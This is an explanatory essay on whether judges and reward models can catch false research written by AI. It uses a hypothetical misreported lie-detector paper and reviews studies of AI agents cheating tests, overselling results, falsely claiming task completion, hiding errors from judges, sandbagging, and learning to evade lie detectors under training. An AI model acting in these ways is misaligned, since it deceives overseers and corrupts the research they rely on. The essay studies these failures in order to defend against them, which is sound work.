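# Can reward signals and human judges reliably detect false research written by a capable AI?

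## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now run experiments, write code and draft research papers. Developers train them partly by scoring their work and adjusting them to produce more of the kind that scores highly. The scores come from people or from other AI models used in their place. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, disagree about how well this scoring detects false research, some of which might earn the same reward as sound work.

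Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and work unattended for hours, to build a lie detector for other language models. The agent collects 2,000 answers from a chat model. Half are honest, and half are lies that the agent instructed the chat model to tell. For each answer, the agent records the chat model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it composes a reply) and fits a small program that uses them to sort lies from honest answers. The agent then runs the program on the same 2,000 answers, and it flags 950 of the 1,000 lies. The agent writes a paper whose abstract states that the detector catches 95% of lies and whose results section presents that figure as the outcome of a test on new answers. On new answers, the detector catches only 55% of lies and also flags half of the honest answers, which is little better than chance. It relied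 on features peculiar to the original answers, such as traces of the instruction to lie.

The paper is imaginary, but people want AI to do this kind of research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described building lie detectors for neural networks as safety work that AI systems could take over. He pointed to early results by Collin Burns, who had looked for patterns inside a network that correlate with whether a statement is true.

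Later performance has also fallen short of a headline figure in practice. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to let a weak AI model teach a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method from 0 (the strong model ends up no better than its teacher) to 1 (it does as well as it could). Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days. Their best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, using tasks the copies had not seen while developing it. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That last trial covered a single method with a simple way of scoring, so it may not be typical. The 0.97 was accurate, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict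 results on large models. Anthropic ran and published the extra tests that revealed the shortfall, a step missing from the lie-detector paper.

### How scores train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it further on scores. In this second stage, the developer gives the model a task, such as building a lie detector and writing up the result, and the model makes several attempts. A judge, which can be a person, a trained model, or a person helped by a model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal. A training program then slightly changes the model's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. For example, if four drafts of the lie-detector paper score 8, 6, 5 and 3, one common method compares each score with the average of 5.5, and shifts the model towards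 the drafts that scored 8 and 6 and away from the other two. This process is repeated many times with different tasks.

Whether the paper is true affects this training loop only through the score. The training program has no access to new answers that the detector gets wrong unless the judge looked at them.

People read far too slowly to supply all the scores that a training run needs. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human verdicts, often choices between two outputs, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores outputs in people's place, including outputs they never saw. It can reproduce their mistakes and add its own.

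In another arrangement, which Pachocki describes in *An Alien Mind* (2026), developers have a judge, usually an AI, compare a model's actions with a written specification of good behaviour and reward the model accordingly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the approach very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on how much the oversight covered during training and on how the model generalises from there.

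### Detection rate and false alarm rate

A judge can fail by passing false work or by rejecting sound work, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two errors. For example, a judge might read 1,000 AI-written papers, of which 200 are false.

| | Judge flags the paper as false | Judge passes the paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False papers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound papers | 80 | 720 | 800 |

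The detection rate is the share of false papers that the judge flags, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound papers that the judge wrongly flags, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since a judge who flags every paper has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. The abstract in the example has the same defect because the agent gave no figure for honest answers, and a detector that calls every answer a lie would catch all the lies.

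How far a reader can trust a paper that has passed also depends on what share of the submitted papers are false. In the table, 80 of the 800 passed papers are false, or 10%. If half of the 1,000 papers were false and the judge kept the same two rates, 200 of the 650 passed papers would be false, or about 31%.

An average can also hide a blind spot, a kind of error that the judge almost never flags. Suppose that 120 of the 200 false papers contain arithmetic slips and the other 80 contain results from the wrong dataset. A judge who catches every slip but misses every wrong dataset scores 60%, the same as a judge who catches 60% of each kind. Only the first judge would accept the lie-detector paper every time.

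### Forms of falsehood and their causes

A false research output is any paper, proof, result or assessment whose claims are wrong, or lack the support that the author gives for them. The definition leaves the cause open. Small changes to the lie-detector paper produce quite different forms of falsehood:

- The agent never ran the detector and made up the 95%. This is a fabricated result.
- The agent ran the detector on the 2,000 original answers and reported the figure as a test on new ones. This is the example as it stands, a real number attached to the wrong experiment.
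- The agent adds a theorem that every lie must leave a measurable trace in a network's activations, and one step of the proof does not follow. The proof is invalid even if the theorem happens to be true.
- The agent tests the detector properly, on new answers from one small model, and concludes that developers can now trust what any language model tells them. The result is sound and the conclusion overstated.

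A judge needs different evidence or knowledge to detect each of these falsehoods. The records of the agent's runs would expose the fabricated figure and the misattributed one, and a patient mathematician could find the bad step in the proof. No record would expose the overstated conclusion, because recognizing it requires knowing how far findings from one small model generalize to others.

The cause is separate from the form. In the simplest account of the lie-detector paper, the agent made an honest error. Its test script loaded the wrong file, and the agent mistook the result for one from a test on new answers.

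Alternatively, the work may have been shaped to look good. Papers with strong headline figures scored well in earlier training, so the agent learned to report whichever run gave the best number and to make it sound as impressive as possible, with no further plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes much the same habit in the AI systems of April 2026, which oversold their work, left problems out and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That essay rests on one researcher's experience. Anthropic had a monitoring model read about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), and reported in August 2026 that 39 of them, or 2.4%, contained attempts at cheating. The company had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting the test answers from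 a remote server and by cherry-picking results. It was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but the monitor could have missed an agent that did not.

The remaining cause is strategic deception, in which the agent knowingly gives a false output in pursuit of an aim that it hides from the judge. Here the agent knows that the detector fails on new answers, and prefers this because a working detector might expose its own lies. Strategic deception is not always clearly distinct from work shaped to look good, since an agent that copies the test answers may well know that it has not earned its score. Such cheating still counts as work shaped to look good unless the agent is also secretly pursuing a further aim. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues,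 2026) draws a similar boundary, reserving the word "scheming" for an agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and allowing that an agent without one may sometimes cheat.

All three histories can produce the same paper, with the same 95% figure. A judge who reads only the paper cannot tell which history produced it, even after discovering that the figure is wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. A wrong file name calls for a corrected script, and a habit of overselling calls for a change in training. Strategic deception would put everything else the agent has written in doubt.

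In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. People usually do both at once with a human colleague, because they have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right. Carlsmith expects that evidence to be harder to get for an AI, so judges would have to rely more on reading the paper itself.

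### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a reading can establish depends on the task. In November 2024, Jan Leike divided tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument mostly concerns fuzzy tasks, then defined the two terms. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

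Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very well, so their scores make good training material. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people also judge with systematic errors. Systematic errors matter because a majority vote among ten reviewers will remove many unrelated mistakes but will confirm a mistaken assumption that all ten share.

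The lie-detector project contains both sorts of task. Counting how many of 1,000 lies the program flagged is crisp, and anyone with the data can repeat it. The company, though, cares about whether a detector built on instructed lies would also catch a model that lies for reasons of its own, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy question. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) gives a similar question as an example of a problem that is hard to turn into a number: whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

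Researchers who automate safety work have so far tended to choose crisp tasks deliberately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, the full report behind Anthropic's August figures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set their agents to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery of the user. Public benchmarks already measure these faults, so researchers can judge a fix by its test score instead of relying on a fallible person's opinion. Someone still had to choose the benchmarks, and Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts designing such measures as conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress.

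### What reliable detection asks for, and why it matters now

A judge detects false research robustly if its detection rate stays high when the research or the system that produces it changes. A high rate on one batch of papers would not be enough to show this.

One such change is a move to harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The testers could easily recognise those false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas a judge assessing work on an open research problem doesn't know whether it can be solved.

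The rate also has to hold while training continues. Each round of scores changes the system, and the judge's own verdicts help determine how it changes. A rate measured last month therefore describes an earlier version of the system.

Another difficulty is the growth of the system's abilities beyond those of its judges. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) treated this as a problem of how to extend training on human feedback as AI takes on harder tasks. Some of the methods that now help judges may become less useful as systems improve. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and Anthropic's confidence in its count of 39 cheating attempts depends on the same kind of written reasoning.

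The question is pressing because developers intend to hand much of their safety research to AI. In episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's new Superalignment team, discussed a plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had reached a milestone in automating its research, with agents speeding up experiments across its teams. Pachocki says the company's first priority is an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Anthropic has written that it might want Claude to align its own stronger successors once Claude surpasses the best human researchers. In a first trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version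 of Claude Opus 4.8. Its corrections closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

According to Carlsmith, the main reason for such plans is that making very capable AI safe may take an enormous amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are few and slow. These plans also make a false paper more harmful. If the company in the example relies on its detector to decide whether the next model is honest enough to release, and that model then does the safety research for its successor, the company will be trusting both models partly because of the mistaken 95% figure.

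Optimists such as Shulman argue that training pushes a system to do good work wherever people can evaluate it, and that people can verify much more than they could produce themselves. Pessimists such as Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to notice, so research can pass extensive checks and still be badly wrong.

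## How a reward turns a judge's verdict into pressure for or against false claims

Even if a judge misses some errors, training favours false claims only when they earn a higher average score than honest work. That depends on how often the judge catches false claims, how large the penalty is when it does, and how often an honest attempt would have succeeded.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent can either attempt a research project honestly or write a false paper. An honest attempt succeeds with probability q, in which case the judge approves it and the agent scores 1. If the attempt fails, the agent reports the failure and scores 0. The judge catches a false paper with probability d, in which case the agent receives a penalty P. If the judge misses it, the agent scores 1, the same as for a sound paper.

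Honest work earns q on average. The false paper earns (1 − d) − dP, or 1 − d(1 + P). Falsehood therefore pays when 1 − d(1 + P) is greater than q, which rearranges to:

d < (1 − q)/(1 + P)

Suppose honest attempts to build the lie detector from the opening example succeed 40% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.6/2, or 0.30, so a judge who catches a third of false papers is good enough. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.95/2, or 0.475, and with the same judge the reward now favors false claims. Raising the penalty to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.95/5, or 0.19.

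Hard problems therefore need better judges or heavier penalties. But judges also tend to struggle to spot errors on the problems where honest attempts usually fail. The agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

With no penalty, the threshold is 1 − q, and a judge would have to catch 95% of false papers on the hardest project. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that much of today's training and testing has roughly this defect because it rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, like an exam that gives no credit for a blank answer. They want developers to change how existing benchmarks score answers, and doubt that adding new tests for made-up facts would be enough.

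One such change is to reward an honest report of failure. If that report earns r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 − q)(1 − r)/(1 + P). With q at 0.05 and the penalty P at 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.475 to about 0.24.

### False alarms and the limits of punishment

So far the judge has never flagged honest work. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags an honest submission with probability f, whether it reports a success or a failure, and that this also costs P. Honest work then earns (1 − f)q − fP on average, and falsehood pays when:

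d < (1 − q + f(q + P))/(1 + P)

| Chance of honest success (q) | Penalty (P) | False alarm rate (f) | Falsehood pays if the detection rate is below | Average score of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.355 |

A false alarm rate of 10% raises the catch rate needed to deter falsehood in the last case from 0.19 to 0.27. It also makes the average reward for honest work negative. A judge who catches 30% of false papers would still deter falsehood, which would average −0.5, but an agent that hands in nothing would earn 0 and do better than an honest one. To keep the average for honest work on this project above zero, the penalty would have to stay below 0.45, and the judge would then need to catch about 69% of false papers. No penalty, however large, can lower the required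 catch rate below the false alarm rate, so a judge who flags sound and false papers equally often deters nothing.

Economists have studied this problem in criminal justice. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, standard theory predicts that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, and that wrongful convictions do more damage when people are averse to risk or loss. Lando and Mungan (2018) dispute this, arguing that wrongful convictions may instead discourage harmless acts, or even increase deterrence. In AI training, a heavy penalty for false claims might similarly discourage honest attempts at hard problems.

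Heavy penalties also discourage honest work when the agent is unsure whether its result is right. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should decline whenever p is below 0.5. With a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, it should decline unless it is at least 80% likely to be right, a threshold that would rule out most research.

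Models can learn to decline almost everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that the +1, 0, −1 scheme caused excessive declining early in training, followed by a collapse from which the model did not recover. When the model declines a question on every attempt, every attempt scores 0, so none beats the average and training has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents the result as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. Other researchers have trained models successfully with the same scheme, so the collapse is avoidable. *TIAR* proposes basing the reward for declining on the question's difficulty, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

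### Training against a lie detector

The threshold formula assumes that the agent has two fixed options and that the judge has a single detection rate, d. In practice, training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that never fabricates a result is never rewarded for fabricating one, even where doing so would earn a higher reward. The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. The judge that never caught wrong datasets had an overall detection rate of 60%, above the 0.475 threshold, but d is zero for papers with that error, so the reward favors false claims in those papers.

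Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how much these complications matter. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive one. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

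Cundy and Gleave's experiment assumes that careful human checking is expensive and that cheap judges prefer a lie they haven't noticed to a truthful answer. They therefore used correct labels for only 5% of the conversations, and trained a lie detector on those labels and the model's internal activations. The detector helped to score the rest. A truthful answer earned 1, a detected lie earned −1, and an undetected lie earned 2. They used these scores to simulate human choices between answers, and trained language models, mostly a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on those choices.

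If the detection rate d had stayed fixed, lying would have earned a higher average reward than honesty only when d was below one third, where 2(1 − d) − d exceeds 1. But with GRPO, a training method that compares each of the model's attempts with their average, the share of deceptive answers rose above 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. One model trained against a detector with a 57% detection rate lied 93% of the time, while another trained against a detector with a 95% rate lied 8% of the time.

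The gap between one third and three quarters probably arose because the rate was measured on the lies in the dataset, and the model learned to tell other lies. The models trained against weaker detectors evaded them with very high probability. Many of their lies still scored as more suspicious than truthful answers but stayed under the cutoff. A stricter cutoff could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

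Deception also depended on how freely the model could explore. DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers rather than answers the model writes during training, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Under GRPO, a penalty for drifting from an earlier, more honest version of the model had a similar effect. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught around 90% of lies.

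That last result offers limited reassurance, because Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty to a reward model that had seen too few successful lies to learn to score them highly. With a more accurate reward model, deception generally rose at the same detection rate. The researchers expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the detection rate needed for safety. They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the model close to an honest reference, and reserving a separate monitor to check for evasion. These findings and recommendations rest on one dataset, in which lies flatly contradicted facts in the conversation, and false research is rarely so obvious.

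It is doubtful that existing detectors can reach 90%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined an earlier detector that was reported to have a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. They found that its cutoff had been set incorrectly, and that the corrected detection rate was 73.2%. That is close to the rate at which Cundy and Gleave's models turned to lying, though the detectors and the lies differed.

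Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested four detectors on two sorts of lie. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations in answers about AI safety. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.50. The three detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The researchers did not train any of the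 models against the detectors, so these figures do not measure how well the detectors work on models that have learned to evade them.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to retract or correct its own false statements, and took most of the reward signal from probes, small programs that read a model's activations. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change the activations they read only by changing the text. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model itself, and the rest from inserting and applying its corrections. The model made almost as many factual claims as before, 63.4 per answer against 63.6, so the improvement did not come simply from claiming less.

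Prasad and colleagues concluded that, in this case, the behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, though they allow that more training might change this. A bogus correction that fooled the probe would have received no more reward than a genuine one, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's earlier experiment an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the 58% could include errors shared by both stages, although the researchers also checked labels by hand.

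### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge with perfect reasoning can still reward the wrong thing if the evidence is incomplete. For instance, a company that reads the lie-detector paper sees none of the runs behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what training does in this situation.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software, and the judge sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without one could mean that the agent skipped the step or that it hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped step 0. A judge who sees the error gives −5. A judge who sees no error, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, gives 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's score even though it makes the outcome worse. It lowers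 the score only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and the judge suspects that silence means the agent skipped the work. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the earlier failure deceptive inflation. Formally, deceptive inflation makes the judge overestimate the work by more and makes the work look better overall, while overjustification makes the judge underestimate the work by less but makes the work itself worse.

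Their central theorem says that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not the behaviour that is best. The reasoning takes a few lines. For any way of behaving:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value. So either its overestimate must be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification.

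The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that training finds the best-scoring behaviour from unlimited comparisons. It therefore gives the direction of the pressure but not how far an actual training run will go. The theorem also covers methods such as DPO that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem would not arise for a judge who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that, because such a judge would estimate the agent's average performance correctly even without seeing the work. Human judges do not meet these conditions, especially while training keeps changing the agent.

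Lang and colleagues show that developers sometimes cannot correct for what the judge cannot see, even with an exact model of the judge's beliefs. Some differences in value never affect the judge's expectations about anything visible, so no number of verdicts can reveal them. They call these differences the ambiguity. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the verdicts cannot reveal how the two cases differ in value. In the example with long logs, there is no ambiguity, and the verdicts determine the value of every course of events up to a constant. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in modelling the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

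The researchers tried the correction in four small simulations. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best behaviour in three of them, while standard training never found it. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain.

Later work has looked for more practical versions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watching a video believed that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. The paper proposes treating their approval as approval of grasping the ball, which is what they thought they saw, but concedes that nobody can model such beliefs precisely. *RLHS* (2025) suggests collecting verdicts after the consequences are known, when judges have to guess less. For a research paper, that could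 mean scoring it after someone has tried the detector on new answers, which is slower and depends on someone running the right test.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

The methods so far are meant to raise the judge's detection rate or change what the judge sees. Another approach makes honesty easier to reward. It has a precedent in self-reporting by offenders, which Polinsky and Shavell cover in their survey of the economic theory of law enforcement. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then writes a separate confession. There it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated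 can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains the incentive with a coding task. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them, so cheating earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that cheated can easily describe how it did so, and the judge can easily check the description. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward than a false one. In the terms of the threshold formula with no penalty, d is 0.5 in both stages. For the answer, q is 0.1, so d is below the threshold of 0.9. For the confession, q might be 0.95, in which case d is above the threshold of 0.05.

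OpenAI tested this by deliberately training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's true length, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The result supports the argument for faults that are easy to point out, but few faults in research are as easy to confirm as a wrong word count.

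OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because this figure combines both events, the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. Tests designed to provoke dishonest confessions, rather than bad behaviour, might give a different result.

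Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction, whereas before it had often expressed uncertainty. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, in this case because it has been told that a high score will prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the high score. A judge would need to know that motive to distinguish strategic deception from an ordinary mistake.

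Related experiments suggest that training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, and the model then tended to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed to conceal them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights, which is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, as it could if both shared the same weights.

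Confessions would help more with the version of the lie-detector paper in which the agent knowingly reported its best run, because the agent could say so and a judge could check. An agent that didn't know its script had loaded the wrong file would believe its result and have nothing to confess. OpenAI found that in nearly all missed confessions, the model was confused or unaware of its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the faults the judge asks about without mentioning those that nobody thought to ask about.

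The incentive to disclose a fault is also weaker when the fault is subtle. Suppose a judge would notice an undisclosed fault only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time and lower the score. Not mentioning the fault then earns a higher average score.

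## Which errors survive training against a judge

Errors that a judge rarely notices can become more common during training, even if the judge gets no worse at spotting them. Suppose a model writes one paper for each of 1,000 projects, and 300 of the papers are false. Of these, 200 contain arithmetic slips, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and 100 use results from the wrong dataset, which the judge catches 10% of the time. The judge never flags a sound paper. It therefore rejects 180 of the papers with slips and 10 of those with wrong-dataset results. It accepts the other 810 papers, of which 110 (13.6%) are false.

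Training then compares several attempts at each project. If some attempts are sound, they score best on average, and the model gets better at that project. If the project is too hard for the model, every attempt is false, and the scores differ only by the kind of error. A paper with the wrong dataset passes nine times in ten and a paper with a slip only once in ten, so training pushes the model towards using the wrong dataset. The table compares the starting point with two possible results of training.

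| | Before training | All errors become wrong datasets | The model learns to avoid slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with slips | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Papers with the wrong dataset | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Rejected papers | 190 | 30 | 10 |
| False share of accepted papers | 13.6% | 27.8% | 9.1% |

In the middle case, the overall detection rate drops from 63% to 10%, even though the judge catches each kind of error at the same rate as before. Rejections fall sharply in both cases, so a developer who tracks only rejections would think the system had improved.

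### Overoptimising a reward model

In practice the shift is gradual, and researchers have measured it most carefully for reward models, whose mistakes training can exploit in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

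They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score R followed a different curve for each of two methods:

- In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best: R = d(α − βd).
- In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself: R = d(α − β log d).

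Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at d = 2, or picking from about 150 answers. Picking from about 24 million would bring the score back to 0, no better than taking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

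Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

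The problem also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences between answers as a stand-in for the truth. Correcting for answer length, which weaker models tended to exploit, did not remove the decline.

The newest work in this line asks how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as:

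√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Their proof explains the logarithm. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of N answers beats the average by at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation gets no more information from the comparisons and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ignoring constants, doubling the maximum gain would require raising the number of labels to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

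These gold-model experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, but not the judge's own errors. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, but that noise was random and would average out over enough labels, whereas a judge's blind spot would not.

### Rare but very large errors

Random noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real, and true quality keeps rising with it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that much depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

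The reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by producing extremely overrated outputs slightly more often. Suppose a model changes so that one output in a thousand scores above 10,000, which raises its average reward by roughly 10 points or more. If the original model produced such outputs with probability 1 in 100 million, the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.01 units. If that probability had instead shrunk exponentially, to e^(−10,000), the same change would produce a divergence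 of about 10 units. In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence approaches zero as the overrated outputs become more extreme and less frequent. The other 999 outputs are no better than before, so the average reward rises while true quality barely changes.

The theorem also shows that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty on KL divergence raises true quality without limit. The researchers found two similar outcomes when they modelled training as keeping only outputs above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining outputs either falls back to the original average or grows indefinitely, depending on the errors.

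Kwa and colleagues then looked for very large scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores they sampled appeared to follow a roughly normal distribution, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Replacing 1% of outputs with the best example they found would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and future reward models may differ.

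Capping the reward prevents enormous scores but does not remove the selection effect. In the opening example, a paper scores only 0 or 1, yet every error the judge makes favours a false paper, so the errors are not independent of quality. The reassuring half of the theorem requires that independence, and the researchers say reward models seem to violate it in practice.

### What training does to human judges

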